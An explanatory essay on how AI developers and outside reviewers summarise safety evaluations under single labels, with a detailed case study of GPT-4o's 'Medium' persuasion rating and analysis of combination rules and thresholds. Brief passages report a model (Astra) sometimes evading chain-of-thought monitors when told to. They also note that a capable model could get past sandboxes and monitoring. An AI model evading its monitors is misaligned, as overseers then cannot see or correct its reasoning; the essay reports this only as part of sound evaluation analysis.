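# How to report AI evaluation results honestly under a single summary label

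## What a summary label is and where safety reports use one

Before an AI company releases a large model, it usually tests the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour and publishes the results in a document called a system card. A summary label is one word, grade, number or colour that stands for several of those results, such as "High", "very low risk" or "C+". Some labels come from the companies themselves and others from outside reviewers. Labels save readers time, but they all leave out some of the detail. Reporting honestly under a label means that a reader who starts with it, and may read nothing else, ends up believing roughly what the tests support.

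On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was about to release, had become its first to reach the level "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second benchmark from 20 newer high-severity flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On that benchmark, Astra ran code of its own choosing far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine after the browser opened an HTML file. It also chained several flaws in a hardened operating system to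 get from an ordinary user account to full control.

Readers cannot tell from the label "Critical" that the evidence consists of a percentage that has reached its maximum, a comparison between two models, and two demonstrations for which the announcement gives no success rate. They also cannot tell that, according to OpenAI, the results it shows come from a configuration with special access for defensive security work, which ordinary customers do not get.

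### Findings, thresholds and what lies between them

A finding, such as Astra's 100%, is the result of one evaluation under stated conditions, before anyone draws a verdict from it. A threshold is the point at which a finding, or a judgement on several findings, changes the label. A model can meet OpenAI's threshold for Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human involvement, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Neither condition contains a number, so a benchmark score alone cannot meet the threshold. Somebody at OpenAI had to judge that the V8 flaws, the browser and the operating system together amounted to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

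Mitigation state means whether the testers ran the system with or without its safeguards, which can make a very large difference to the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers one model under two names. A small number of vetted partners get Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. The general public gets Fable 5, which has the same weights but uses automatic filters to detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On tests of skills such as writing exploits, Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8.

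Residual risk is the risk that someone judges to remain once safeguards are in place. It can be small even when capability is high. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, but wrote in the same announcement that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. Confidence is the strength of the evidence for a verdict, and it can fall without the verdict changing. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

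### The parts of a qualified claim

A qualified claim states what a test found and under what conditions. In *Reading Tables in AI Safety Reports*, Samadi (2026) lists seven questions to ask about any table of safety results, and they make a good working list of those conditions. Samadi developed the questions by closely reading documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and did not test them on readers.

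The system tested comes first, because a model's name may refer to the bare model, an agent with tools, or a version with its refusals removed. The measure is the rule that turns behaviour into a number. Some benchmarks count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in five attempts. A model that succeeds 40% of the time on each independent attempt would score about 92%, since it fails all five only 8% of the time. The comparison is the reference point for that number, such as an earlier model, a human expert or a control group without AI. The threshold and the mitigation state come next. Uncertainty includes the spread between repeated runs and unquantified doubts, such as whether a safe stand-in task resembles the dangerous real one.

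Samadi's last question is what public claim a table makes possible and where that claim would overreach. For a safety report, the easiest version of this question to check is what someone will do differently because of the result.

Here is an invented sentence that has all seven parts.

> The May version of Model X solved 18 of 40 exploit-writing tasks at the first attempt, with its misuse filters off and a code-execution tool attached. Its predecessor solved 7, and the threshold for extra safeguards is 20. Five repeat runs gave scores between 15 and 21, so the developer will give access only to vetted customers until it has run a larger test.

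Without the note about filters, a reader would assume that any customer could obtain the result of 18 out of 40, and without the repeat runs, they would think the model was safely below the threshold of 20. A single label has to be either "below threshold", which fits the main result, or "at threshold", which fits the top of the range and the precaution the developer took.

### The labels now in use

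OpenAI's levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, which tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Severe harm in this framework means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model is High if its capabilities add significantly to existing routes to such harm, and Critical if they open a new kind of route that has no ready precedent. (The "Medium" that OpenAI once gave GPT-4o belongs to an earlier scheme; OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the reduction to two levels.)

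The definitions differ by area. In biology and chemistry, High means that the model gives people with only a basic technical background enough help, beyond what 2021 tools would give them, to create a known threat. Critical means that it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that it can complete the whole production of a threat unaided when connected to laboratory equipment. In cybersecurity, High means that the model removes the bottlenecks that keep attacks from growing in scale, for instance by automating entire operations against reasonably hardened targets. In self-improvement, High means that the model is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, by the standards of 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by a superhuman research agent, or by a generation's worth of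 progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist. There are perhaps a few hundred such specialists, and a team with only the best AI models of 2023 would have had to recruit one.

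Anthropic also gives verdicts in ordinary words. It judged the alignment risk of Mythos 5 (roughly, the risk that the model itself acts harmfully against its developer's intentions) to be "very low". The card's executive summary originally had "low", which Anthropic corrected sixteen days later to match the body of the document. Verdicts like this rest on a lot of argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims before its overall assessment of misalignment risk, and several of them are themselves verdicts in words, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". A verdict can also become a premise for the next one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 discusses that model's alignment risk by comparing it with the "very low" risk of Fable 5.

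The best-developed labels from outside the companies are the letter grades in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, seven expert reviewers graded nine companies on evidence the institute gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

| Label | Issuer | What it covers | What it triggers |
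|---|---|---|---|
| High | OpenAI | Capability that adds significantly to existing routes to severe harm | Security controls during development, and safeguards before release |
| Critical | OpenAI | Capability that opens a new kind of route to severe harm | Safeguards during development too, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what would meet a Critical standard |
| CB-1 | Anthropic | Significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, continual testing for ways round them, and security measures |
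| CB-2 | Anthropic | A substitute for scarce expertise in novel weapons | Protections at least as strong, over a wider set of uses, and policy recommendations to governments |
| "Very low", "low" and similar words | Anthropic | The overall level of risk in one area, such as alignment | No set measure; the verdict feeds Anthropic's judgement of whether benefits justify risks |
| A+ to F | Future of Life Institute | A company's safety practices, on 37 indicators in six domains | Recommendations, which the company may ignore |

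Google DeepMind (2025) has a comparable scheme, Critical Capability Levels, for the threats it believes warrant the most rigorous governance. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

The labels in the table use different scales. OpenAI's "High" describes what a model can do, regardless of how well its safeguards work, while Anthropic's "low" describes risk with safeguards taken into account, so one model could receive both labels. The letter grade rates a company's conduct, which makes it a poor guide to how dangerous any particular model is.

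The definitions behind the labels also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its August risk report lists new wording for the thresholds on novel weapons and on automated AI research. OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but in September it still applied the 2025 wording to Astra.

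A model would meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the pace of AI progress, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to bring still faster progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in a filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from the day before, Anthropic reported that the model fell short. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. Repeating "threshold met" without naming the document will therefore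 mislead some readers.

### Why reports have labels at all

Somebody has to decide whether to release a model, even if the report gives its findings without a verdict. That decision has only a few possible answers, however many tests inform it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's original 2023 policy as a set of if-then commitments, in which stricter safeguards follow if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. Applying such a commitment requires a yes-or-no judgment about whether the model has exceeded that level.

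OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, so it was pausing internal work on the model wherever security did not yet meet stricter requirements. Benchmark scores alone have no such consequence attached. Setting a threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide what its results mean after seeing them, though only somewhat harder while the threshold is defined only in words. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed such a threshold.

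The documents are also long. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong in a series that reviews these cards, treats 200 pages or more as the usual length. Most legislators, journalists and customers will not read that much and will rely on a summary. If the developer does not write one, a headline writer will. The developer at least knows what the tests were, and outsiders can check its summary against the full card.

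A summary can be longer than a label, however. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) puts the safety case for Astra into seven numbered points on a single page. The fifth, which is unfavourable, is that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over its written chain of reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Readers can learn this from the overview in a few minutes and follow a link to the full card, but they couldn't learn it from the word "Critical", which in Astra's case concerns only cybersecurity.

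A label can include one or two conditions in its wording, as in "Critical cybersecurity capability, before safeguards." The other conditions have to go somewhere the reader can reach and has a reason to look. The practical question is which conditions the label must state, and which it can point to, without misleading the reader.

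## One label traced to its findings: GPT-4o's "Medium" risk

In August 2024 OpenAI published a "Medium" risk rating for GPT-4o, a model it had released in May that could take in and produce text, speech and images. GPT-4o is now old, and OpenAI has since abandoned the scale it used for the rating. The case is still worth examining in detail because nearly every step from the experiments to the rating is public.

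OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rates the model's risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity, biological threats, persuasion, and model autonomy, which includes the model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources. Only persuasion scored above Low, so the model's overall rating depends on what OpenAI found about persuasion.

### The two persuasion studies

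In the first study, which tested text, OpenAI compared articles and chatbots generated by GPT-4o with articles by professional human writers. It measured how far each moved people's opinions on abortion, the minimum wage and immigration, and charted liberals and conservatives separately. In aggregate, the AI material was not more persuasive than the human articles, but it was more persuasive in three of 12 instances. OpenAI doesn't define an instance, but the 12 are probably the combinations of three topics, two political groups and two AI formats.

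The card also doesn't define "exceeded", which determines how impressive three out of 12 is. If it means only that the AI's average effect was higher, an AI exactly as persuasive as the professionals would win about six comparisons by chance, so three is a poor result. If it means a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, the same AI would win fewer than one by chance, so three would be some evidence that GPT-4o is better than professionals on particular topics with particular audiences.

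The second study tested voice and used a different measure, the effect on people's party preferences in a hypothetical choice. The more than 3,800 participants all came from US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe, presumably to avoid influencing a close election. Participants either listened to an audio clip or had a conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. OpenAI surveyed the participants again a week later. The values from its chart are below, in the order that reproduces those two percentages.

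| What participants heard | Immediate effect | Effect a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Conversation with a human | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| GPT-4o audio clip | 6.08% | -0.72% |
| Human audio clip | 7.82% | 1.19% |

Most of the effect of talking to a human had also gone after a week, so the fading has more to do with this kind of persuasion than with AI. The card's text gives no margins of error, so it is safest to read the -0.72% as roughly zero. After the second survey, OpenAI played participants clips arguing the opposite side, to limit any lasting influence from the experiment.

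### How the findings became one word

OpenAI pre-registered its thresholds before it saw the results. By those thresholds, voice was Low and text "marginally" crossed into Medium. The card doesn't give the threshold values, so outsiders can't check how far text exceeded the Medium threshold or how far voice fell short of it.

GPT-4o was rated Medium, despite being no more persuasive than human writers, because of how OpenAI (2023) defined the levels of persuasion risk in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Low meant about as persuasive as a low-quality article. Medium meant about as persuasive as typical human-written content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source, or as a conversation with a randomly chosen person. High meant as persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a whole country, and Critical meant able to convince almost anyone to act against their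 own interests.

A model could therefore reach Medium by matching ordinary human persuasion, without beating it. OpenAI was concerned about cost, because ordinary persuasion takes human effort, whereas a model can produce as much of it as anyone wants for almost nothing. OpenAI likened this to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. On this definition, the aggregate result, that GPT-4o was about level with professionals, seems to support the Medium rating at least as well as the three wins do. The definition is less helpful for voice, because OpenAI did not publish the number that determines whether 78% of the human effect is "comparable". OpenAI also described its levels at the time as speculative.

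The Safety Advisory Group, an internal OpenAI panel that reviews such results, then recommended a rating of "borderline medium" for persuasion and Low for the other three categories. Under the framework, a model's overall risk was that of its worst category, so GPT-4o's overall rating became "Medium". On the persuasion scorecard, the rating is "Medium" without "borderline", though the sentence underneath includes "marginally". The overall rating has no qualifier.

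The Low ratings rested on quite different evidence, which readers can't recover from the overall "Medium". In cybersecurity, OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 hacking exercises with ten attempts at each, and the model solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. On autonomy, it failed all 100 trials of the full self-replication tasks, though it managed some of the steps. For biology, OpenAI had experts and novices answer questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, from GPT-4o, or from a special version of GPT-4o that did not refuse.

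OpenAI soon gave other models the same overall label for different reasons, so comparing the labels alone would show no difference between those models and GPT-4o. In September 2024 it rated its o1 models Medium overall because of persuasion and biological weapons, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* also reports an overall rating of Medium, with three categories at that level: persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

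One clear use of the label was to decide whether OpenAI could release GPT-4o. Under its own rule, OpenAI could release only models rated Medium or below once safeguards were in place. GPT-4o passed with a Medium and would also have passed with a Low, so the difference between the two, which OpenAI had run two human studies to determine, didn't affect the decision.

### What the word alone suggests

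A reader who knows only that GPT-4o is "medium risk" could easily believe several things that the evidence doesn't support. The card corrects each one.

| Possible wrong inference | What OpenAI wrote in the card |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o persuades people better than humans do | "not more persuasive than human-written content in aggregate" |
| The new voice feature caused the rating | "the voice modality was classified as low risk" |
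| The effects on opinion last | A week later, the effect was 0.8% for AI conversations and -0.72% for AI audio clips |
| All four categories are Medium | "low risk in all others" |
| The model is well inside the Medium band | "marginally cross into our medium risk threshold from low risk" |

The correction about lasting effects is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI reports a one-week follow-up only for voice, which it rated Low. The card has no follow-up for text, which produced the Medium rating, so a reader can't tell from it whether the effects of text lasted.

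Some of these mistakes appeared in print. Tom's Guide's *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users ‘emotionally attached’* attributed the borderline Medium solely to the speech feature, the reverse of what OpenAI found. McKay made a similar error in *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures* when he called persuasion borderline "particularly in audio". He also wrote that the rating had prompted extra safety measures before release, but the card describes no safeguard that OpenAI added because of the persuasion score. ConductAtlas, a website that summarises companies' policy documents, says OpenAI rated the model Medium for help with weapons of mass destruction and with malicious code, but both ratings were Low.

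The Verge did better. The headline of its article, which beSpacific's *OpenAI says its latest GPT-4o model is 'medium' risk* quotes at length, gave only the word "medium", but the text explained that the overall rating came from the worst of four categories, and that GPT-4o's writing was sometimes more persuasive than human writing but not overall. Business Today's *GPT-4o model is 'medium' risk, according to OpenAI's latest assessment* (2024), a very similar story published a day later, kept the worst-category rule and the finding that some samples were more persuasive than human writing, but omitted that GPT-4o's writing was not more persuasive overall. Pastor's *Beware of Falling in Love With Your Chatbot* correctly reported that text, not voice, had crossed into medium risk, but also left out the aggregate result.

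A handful of articles can't show how often readers misunderstood the label. The label also wasn't the only cause of the errors, since everyone who wrote these pieces had access to the full card. The card itself probably contributed to the mistake about voice. Most of it is about the risks of speech, and OpenAI reports in it that some outside testers worried that false information would be more persuasive when spoken, especially in an emotional voice. That worry was reasonable, but the experiment didn't bear it out. Business Today made a different sort of error by omitting the aggregate result. Each remaining sentence in its story is close to accurate, but a reader would probably come away thinking that GPT-4o writes more persuasively than people do.

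### Three stages of disclosure

OpenAI published the system card almost three months after it released GPT-4o. In its December 2023 framework, it had promised a scorecard showing the risk in each category before and after mitigations. When it announced the model on 13 May 2024, it wrote only that GPT-4o did not score above Medium in any category. Each of the four categories could therefore have been Low or Medium, which left 16 possible sets of ratings, including Low in all four.

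In late July, OpenAI added a short "Risk Scorecard" section to the GPT-4o page. OpenAI gave the overall rating as Medium both before and after mitigations and explained that the highest category rating determines the overall rating, but it still gave no ratings by category. Readers could infer that at least one of the four categories was Medium and none was higher, which left 15 possible combinations. The section was dated 8 May, which suggests that OpenAI had the overall rating before the launch and could have published it then.

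The system card of 8 August showed which of the 15 possibilities was correct and supplied the evidence. Customers had been using GPT-4o throughout, but a reader in May or July could not have known whether the model was slightly persuasive or gave meaningful help to weapons experts. Both earlier statements were true, but they left out the category ratings, so outsiders had nothing specific to check.

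Much of the detail that OpenAI eventually published was good. It compared the model with professional writers and with live human conversation, which are demanding standards, and kept the text and voice results separate. It reported the results that made GPT-4o look unremarkable along with those that made it look risky. It gave a one-sentence reason for each category's rating and stated the rule that produced the overall rating. In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, a close reading of the persuasion section, Samadi (2026) considers the section relatively strong because a reader can reconstruct how the experiments led to the rating. Samadi also expects the label to circulate for longer than its qualifications, and the press stories are at least consistent with that.

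The reconstruction has gaps. The most serious is the missing threshold values, because pre-registration is supposed to let outsiders confirm that nobody changed the thresholds after seeing the results, and they can't do that without the values. OpenAI also gives the number of participants for the voice study but not for the text study, although the text results decided the rating. And the Safety Advisory Group's recommended category ratings covered only the model before mitigations, while the 2023 framework had promised ratings both before and after mitigations.

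### Why OpenAI dropped the label

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework with a version that has no Low or Medium level. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI wanted only levels that lead to specific commitments. GPT-4o's case supports that argument, because its Medium rating had no effect on the release. Capabilities Reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, replaced the scorecard. Separate Safeguards Reports cover how OpenAI designs its protections and checks that they work.

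OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement which of these criteria persuasion failed. The last is a natural guess, because campaigns to change opinion usually take time and other people can answer them. OpenAI wrote that it would address persuasion through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

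*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), a collection of reactions in Fortune, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously refused to release anything above Medium. The change was smaller than that suggests, because the old limit applied to the score after safeguards. OpenAI could already have released a model that scored High before safeguards if the safeguards brought it down to Medium. Under the new framework, OpenAI judges the safeguards separately from the label.

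The removal of persuasion is harder to defend by citing the small print. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision ignored context, since persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, or under authoritarian governments. The GPT-4o studies don't resolve her objection, because they measured American political opinion. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed companies' openness about how they manage risk, but worried that they tend to lower a risk's priority just as their systems begin to approach it. Persuasion fits that pattern fairly well, since it was the only category in which GPT-4o was rated above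 Low.

An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service. He argued that the risk is vaguer than that of a chemical attack or a cyberattack and harder to evaluate before release. The GPT-4o card partly supports his argument. OpenAI measured persuasion with thousands of participants and human comparisons, but only as short-term shifts of opinion after a single clip, article or conversation. A propaganda campaign could run for months and adapt to its audience, and neither study tested anything like that. Still, the difficulty of testing is a reason to be less confident in a rating, and it doesn't make the risk smaller. Under the new framework, a persuasion result like GPT-4o's would not receive a rating.

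## How the combination rule decides what is lost

A combination rule turns several findings or category scores into one label. OpenAI's rule gave each model the level of its worst category, so GPT-4o was rated "Medium" overall. If OpenAI had averaged the four categories instead, GPT-4o would have been rated "Low" on the same evidence.

### Counting the profiles behind a label

A fixed combination rule maps multiple sets of findings to the same label. The number of sets that share a label roughly measures how much a reader who sees only the label doesn't know.

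A model's profile is its list of category levels. The four categories and four levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 profiles. Under the worst-category rule, a model gets Low only if every category is Low, which allows one profile. A model gets Medium if no category is above Medium and at least one is Medium, which allows 2⁴ − 1 = 15 profiles. By the same reasoning, 3⁴ − 2⁴ = 65 profiles give High and 4⁴ − 3⁴ = 175 give Critical.

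A reader who sees "Low" under a worst-category label knows the whole profile, but one who sees "Critical" can rule out only 81 of the 256 possible profiles and can't tell which category is responsible. Cybersecurity, for example, is Critical in 64 of the remaining 175. These counts aren't probabilities, because real models aren't spread evenly over the profiles, but they show that the label is least informative at the top of the scale, where readers have the most at stake.

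Averaging distributes the same profiles quite differently. The right-hand column below shows the result of numbering the levels from 0 to 3, averaging them, and rounding to the nearest level, with halves rounded up.

| Overall label | Profiles under the worst-category rule | Profiles under a rounded average |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 5 |
| Medium | 15 | 101 |
| High | 65 | 135 |
| Critical | 175 | 15 |

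To reach Critical on average, a model needs at least two categories at Critical and none at Low. A model that is Critical in cybersecurity and Low in everything else averages 0.75, which rounds to Medium.

### When each rule is defensible

Suppose two models score (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 4) on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 is worst. Both average 1, but their worst scores are 1 and 4. If a 4 means the model could cause a catastrophe in that category, the three zeros don't make the catastrophe any less likely. For a similar reason, OpenAI's 2023 commitments took effect when any one category rose. OpenAI said that capabilities in different areas don't necessarily improve at the same rate, and that it wanted to "err on the side of safety". A worst-category rule makes sense when one bad score is enough for serious harm and good scores elsewhere can't make up for it.

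When the worst category sets the overall label, readers can't see the levels of the lower-rated categories or how many categories share the worst level, as with the identical overall ratings of GPT-4o and o3-mini. The label also depends on how many categories the developer tracks, since adding one can raise the label but never lower it. If OpenAI had not tracked persuasion, GPT-4o would have been rated Low overall.

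Taking the worst category also ignores how categories combine. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its categories were likely to interact, and its 2025 framework describes one way they could. A model with High cybersecurity capability might also be able to carry out long series of actions without human direction. Such a model could get past the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI uses to track every other risk. Adding up separate category scores would miss this too, because the danger comes from having both abilities at once.

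Averages work well when the scores measure the same thing repeatedly, as with several runs of one test, or when strength in one area compensates for weakness in another. They also require numbers, which levels such as High and Critical don't have. For example, one model might be rated High in all four categories, and another Critical in one, Medium in two and Low in one. If Low, Medium, High and Critical count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, the averages are 2 and 1.25, so the first model looks more dangerous. If they count as 0, 1, 10 and 100, because each step up is thought to multiply the potential harm, the averages are 10 and 25.5, so the second model looks more dangerous.

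The definitions of the levels don't determine which numbering is right. This problem is common in AI testing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels. For the other 22, it is hard to know whether the step from 1 to 2 represents as much harm as the step from 4 to 5.

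A weighted sum at least makes the trade-offs explicit. If cybersecurity has twice the weight of persuasion, a rise of one level in cybersecurity cancels out a fall of two levels in persuasion, and readers who disagree can substitute their own weights. A weighted sum is reasonable when the designer can defend the weights, for instance because all the harms can be measured in money. But a small weight can hide a large change in one category. On the scale from 0 to 3, a category with 5% of the weight could go from Low to Critical and raise the total by only 0.15.

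OpenAI now relies partly on holistic judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Under its 2025 framework, each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI picks beforehand as a sign that the model may have the capability. The Safety Advisory Group considers the results along with all the other evidence, including how sound the tests were. It can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study.

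Holistic judgement is a sensible way to handle evidence of different kinds. It would be hard to write a formula in advance for a case like Astra's, where the model got a perfect score on a benchmark whose answers it might have seen in training. But two panels could look at the same findings and choose different labels. The panel therefore has to publish its reasons, because readers can't check a holistic label from the category levels alone, as they can with a worst-category label.

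### How thresholds turn noise into categories

Test scores vary by chance, and a threshold can turn a small chance difference into a different category. Suppose a system with a true success rate of 48% takes a test of 100 independent items with a cut-off of 50%. On average it will get 48 items right, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.48 × 0.52), or about 5, so it will reach the cut-off about 38% of the time. A system with a true rate of 52% will fall short about 31% of the time.

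Adding more items helps, but only slowly. With 1,000 items, the system with a true rate of 48% would still reach the cut-off about 11% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take roughly 1,700 items, about ten times as many as in GPT-4o's hacking test.

An easier remedy is to publish the uncertainty next to the verdict. A score of 50 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%, and a reader who knows that won't make much of the difference between 49 and 50. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures, and that such benchmarks typically give a single figure without a confidence interval. OpenAI's indicative thresholds are another partial remedy, because a borderline score can lead to further investigation instead of settling the label.

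If a single test crossing its threshold is enough to change the label, adding tests can make wrong labels more common. Suppose a developer runs five independent tests on a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by mistake. The chance that at least one does so, giving the model the wrong label, is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Real tests of one model tend to share prompts, tools and testers, so their errors often occur together, and if they always did, the figure would stay at 5%.

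The developer could require all five tests to cross their thresholds before changing the label. False alarms would be extremely rare, but the developer would miss more real dangers. If each test independently detects a dangerous model 80% of the time, all five will detect it only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If one crossing were enough, the developer would detect the model more than 99.9% of the time.

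For a catastrophic risk, most people would accept the false alarms from a worst-result rule, provided somebody investigates them. An honest report should also give the number of tests and how many crossed their thresholds. The rule gives the same label whether one of five tests crossed its threshold or the only test did, but the first result is much weaker evidence.

### Grids of likelihood and severity

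Many organisations combine findings with a risk matrix, a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The designer assigns each cell a risk level, usually with a colour, before placing any hazards on the grid, so the matrix is a combination rule with two inputs. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such a rule can do worse than chance. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains his argument and tests it on real data.

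Cox's example uses a matrix with four cells. Likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides each at 0.5. A hazard is high-risk if both values are above 0.5, medium if one is, and low if neither is. The actual risk is likelihood multiplied by severity. In this example, worse events are rarer, with likelihood equal to 0.75 minus severity.

A hazard with severity 0.65 and likelihood 0.10 gets a medium rating from the matrix because one value is above 0.5, but its risk is only 0.065. A hazard with severity and likelihood both at 0.375 gets a low rating, although its risk is about 0.141, more than twice as large.

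The same thing happens with every such pair. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal. The "low" cell contains the more nearly equal pairs, with risks from 0.125 to 0.141, and the "medium" cells contain the less equal ones, with risks below 0.125. Someone who used this matrix to choose the larger of a medium risk and a low risk would be wrong every time, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Any sum between 0.5 and 1, not just 0.75, produces the same reversal.

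This depends on severe events being rarer. Vatanpour and colleagues expect that in many, if not most, situations where people use risk matrices, because risk management has already made the most serious hazards less frequent. AI reporting could easily have the same pattern. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for more capable models, so a grid of capability against the chance of successful misuse would probably contain many hazards that are severe but unlikely.

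Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by placing 12 infections from blood transfusions on a larger matrix, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The matrix put the risks in the right order even though severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), with every infection rated medium riskier than every infection rated low. But the largest risk in the low category was 1,000 times the smallest.

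Vatanpour and colleagues found a reversal only after adding four artificial hazards based on a curve they had fitted to the data. Two of these got a medium rating with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real infection, TT virus, got a low rating with an estimated risk of 10. They concluded that the problem was real but limited, and that organisations should use matrices to inform their decisions but not to determine them. This seems fair, though 12 infections are a small sample.

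The end categories of a scale cause another problem, which *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) illustrates with another example from Cox. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The first leak is then rated medium risk because each spill is negligible, and the second is rated high. But the first leak spills 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much fuel as the second. The top frequency category has no upper limit, so a leak that spills once a week gets the same frequency rating as one that spills 840 times. "Critical" has no upper limit either, so two models with that label could differ just as much.

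### What medicine learned from quality scales

Medical researchers had to decide how to combine judgements about evidence well before AI developers did. To find out whether poorly run trials exaggerate a treatment's benefits, reviewers used to give each trial a single quality score. They could choose from dozens of scales, each awarding points for features such as random allocation, blinding and the handling of patients who dropped out.

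In 1999 Peter Jüni and colleagues applied 25 of these scales to the same 17 trials, which compared two kinds of heparin for preventing blood clots after surgery. With six of the scales, the high-quality trials showed no advantage for the newer drug and the low-quality trials did. With seven others, it was the other way round. With the remaining 12, quality made little difference. A reviewer could therefore have reached any of three conclusions about the same trials, depending on which published scale they chose. When Jüni and colleagues examined individual features instead, they found that trials reported larger benefits when the people assessing the outcome knew who had received which drug.

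Cochrane, a large network that publishes reviews of medical evidence, now discourages the use of such scales. Its reviewers judge each source of bias separately, and its current method for randomised trials covers five. They then give an overall judgement that is at least as bad as the worst of the five, and they can lower it further if there are several moderate concerns. Cochrane still gives a summary label, but it no longer adds up points, and readers can see the separate judgements next to the overall one.

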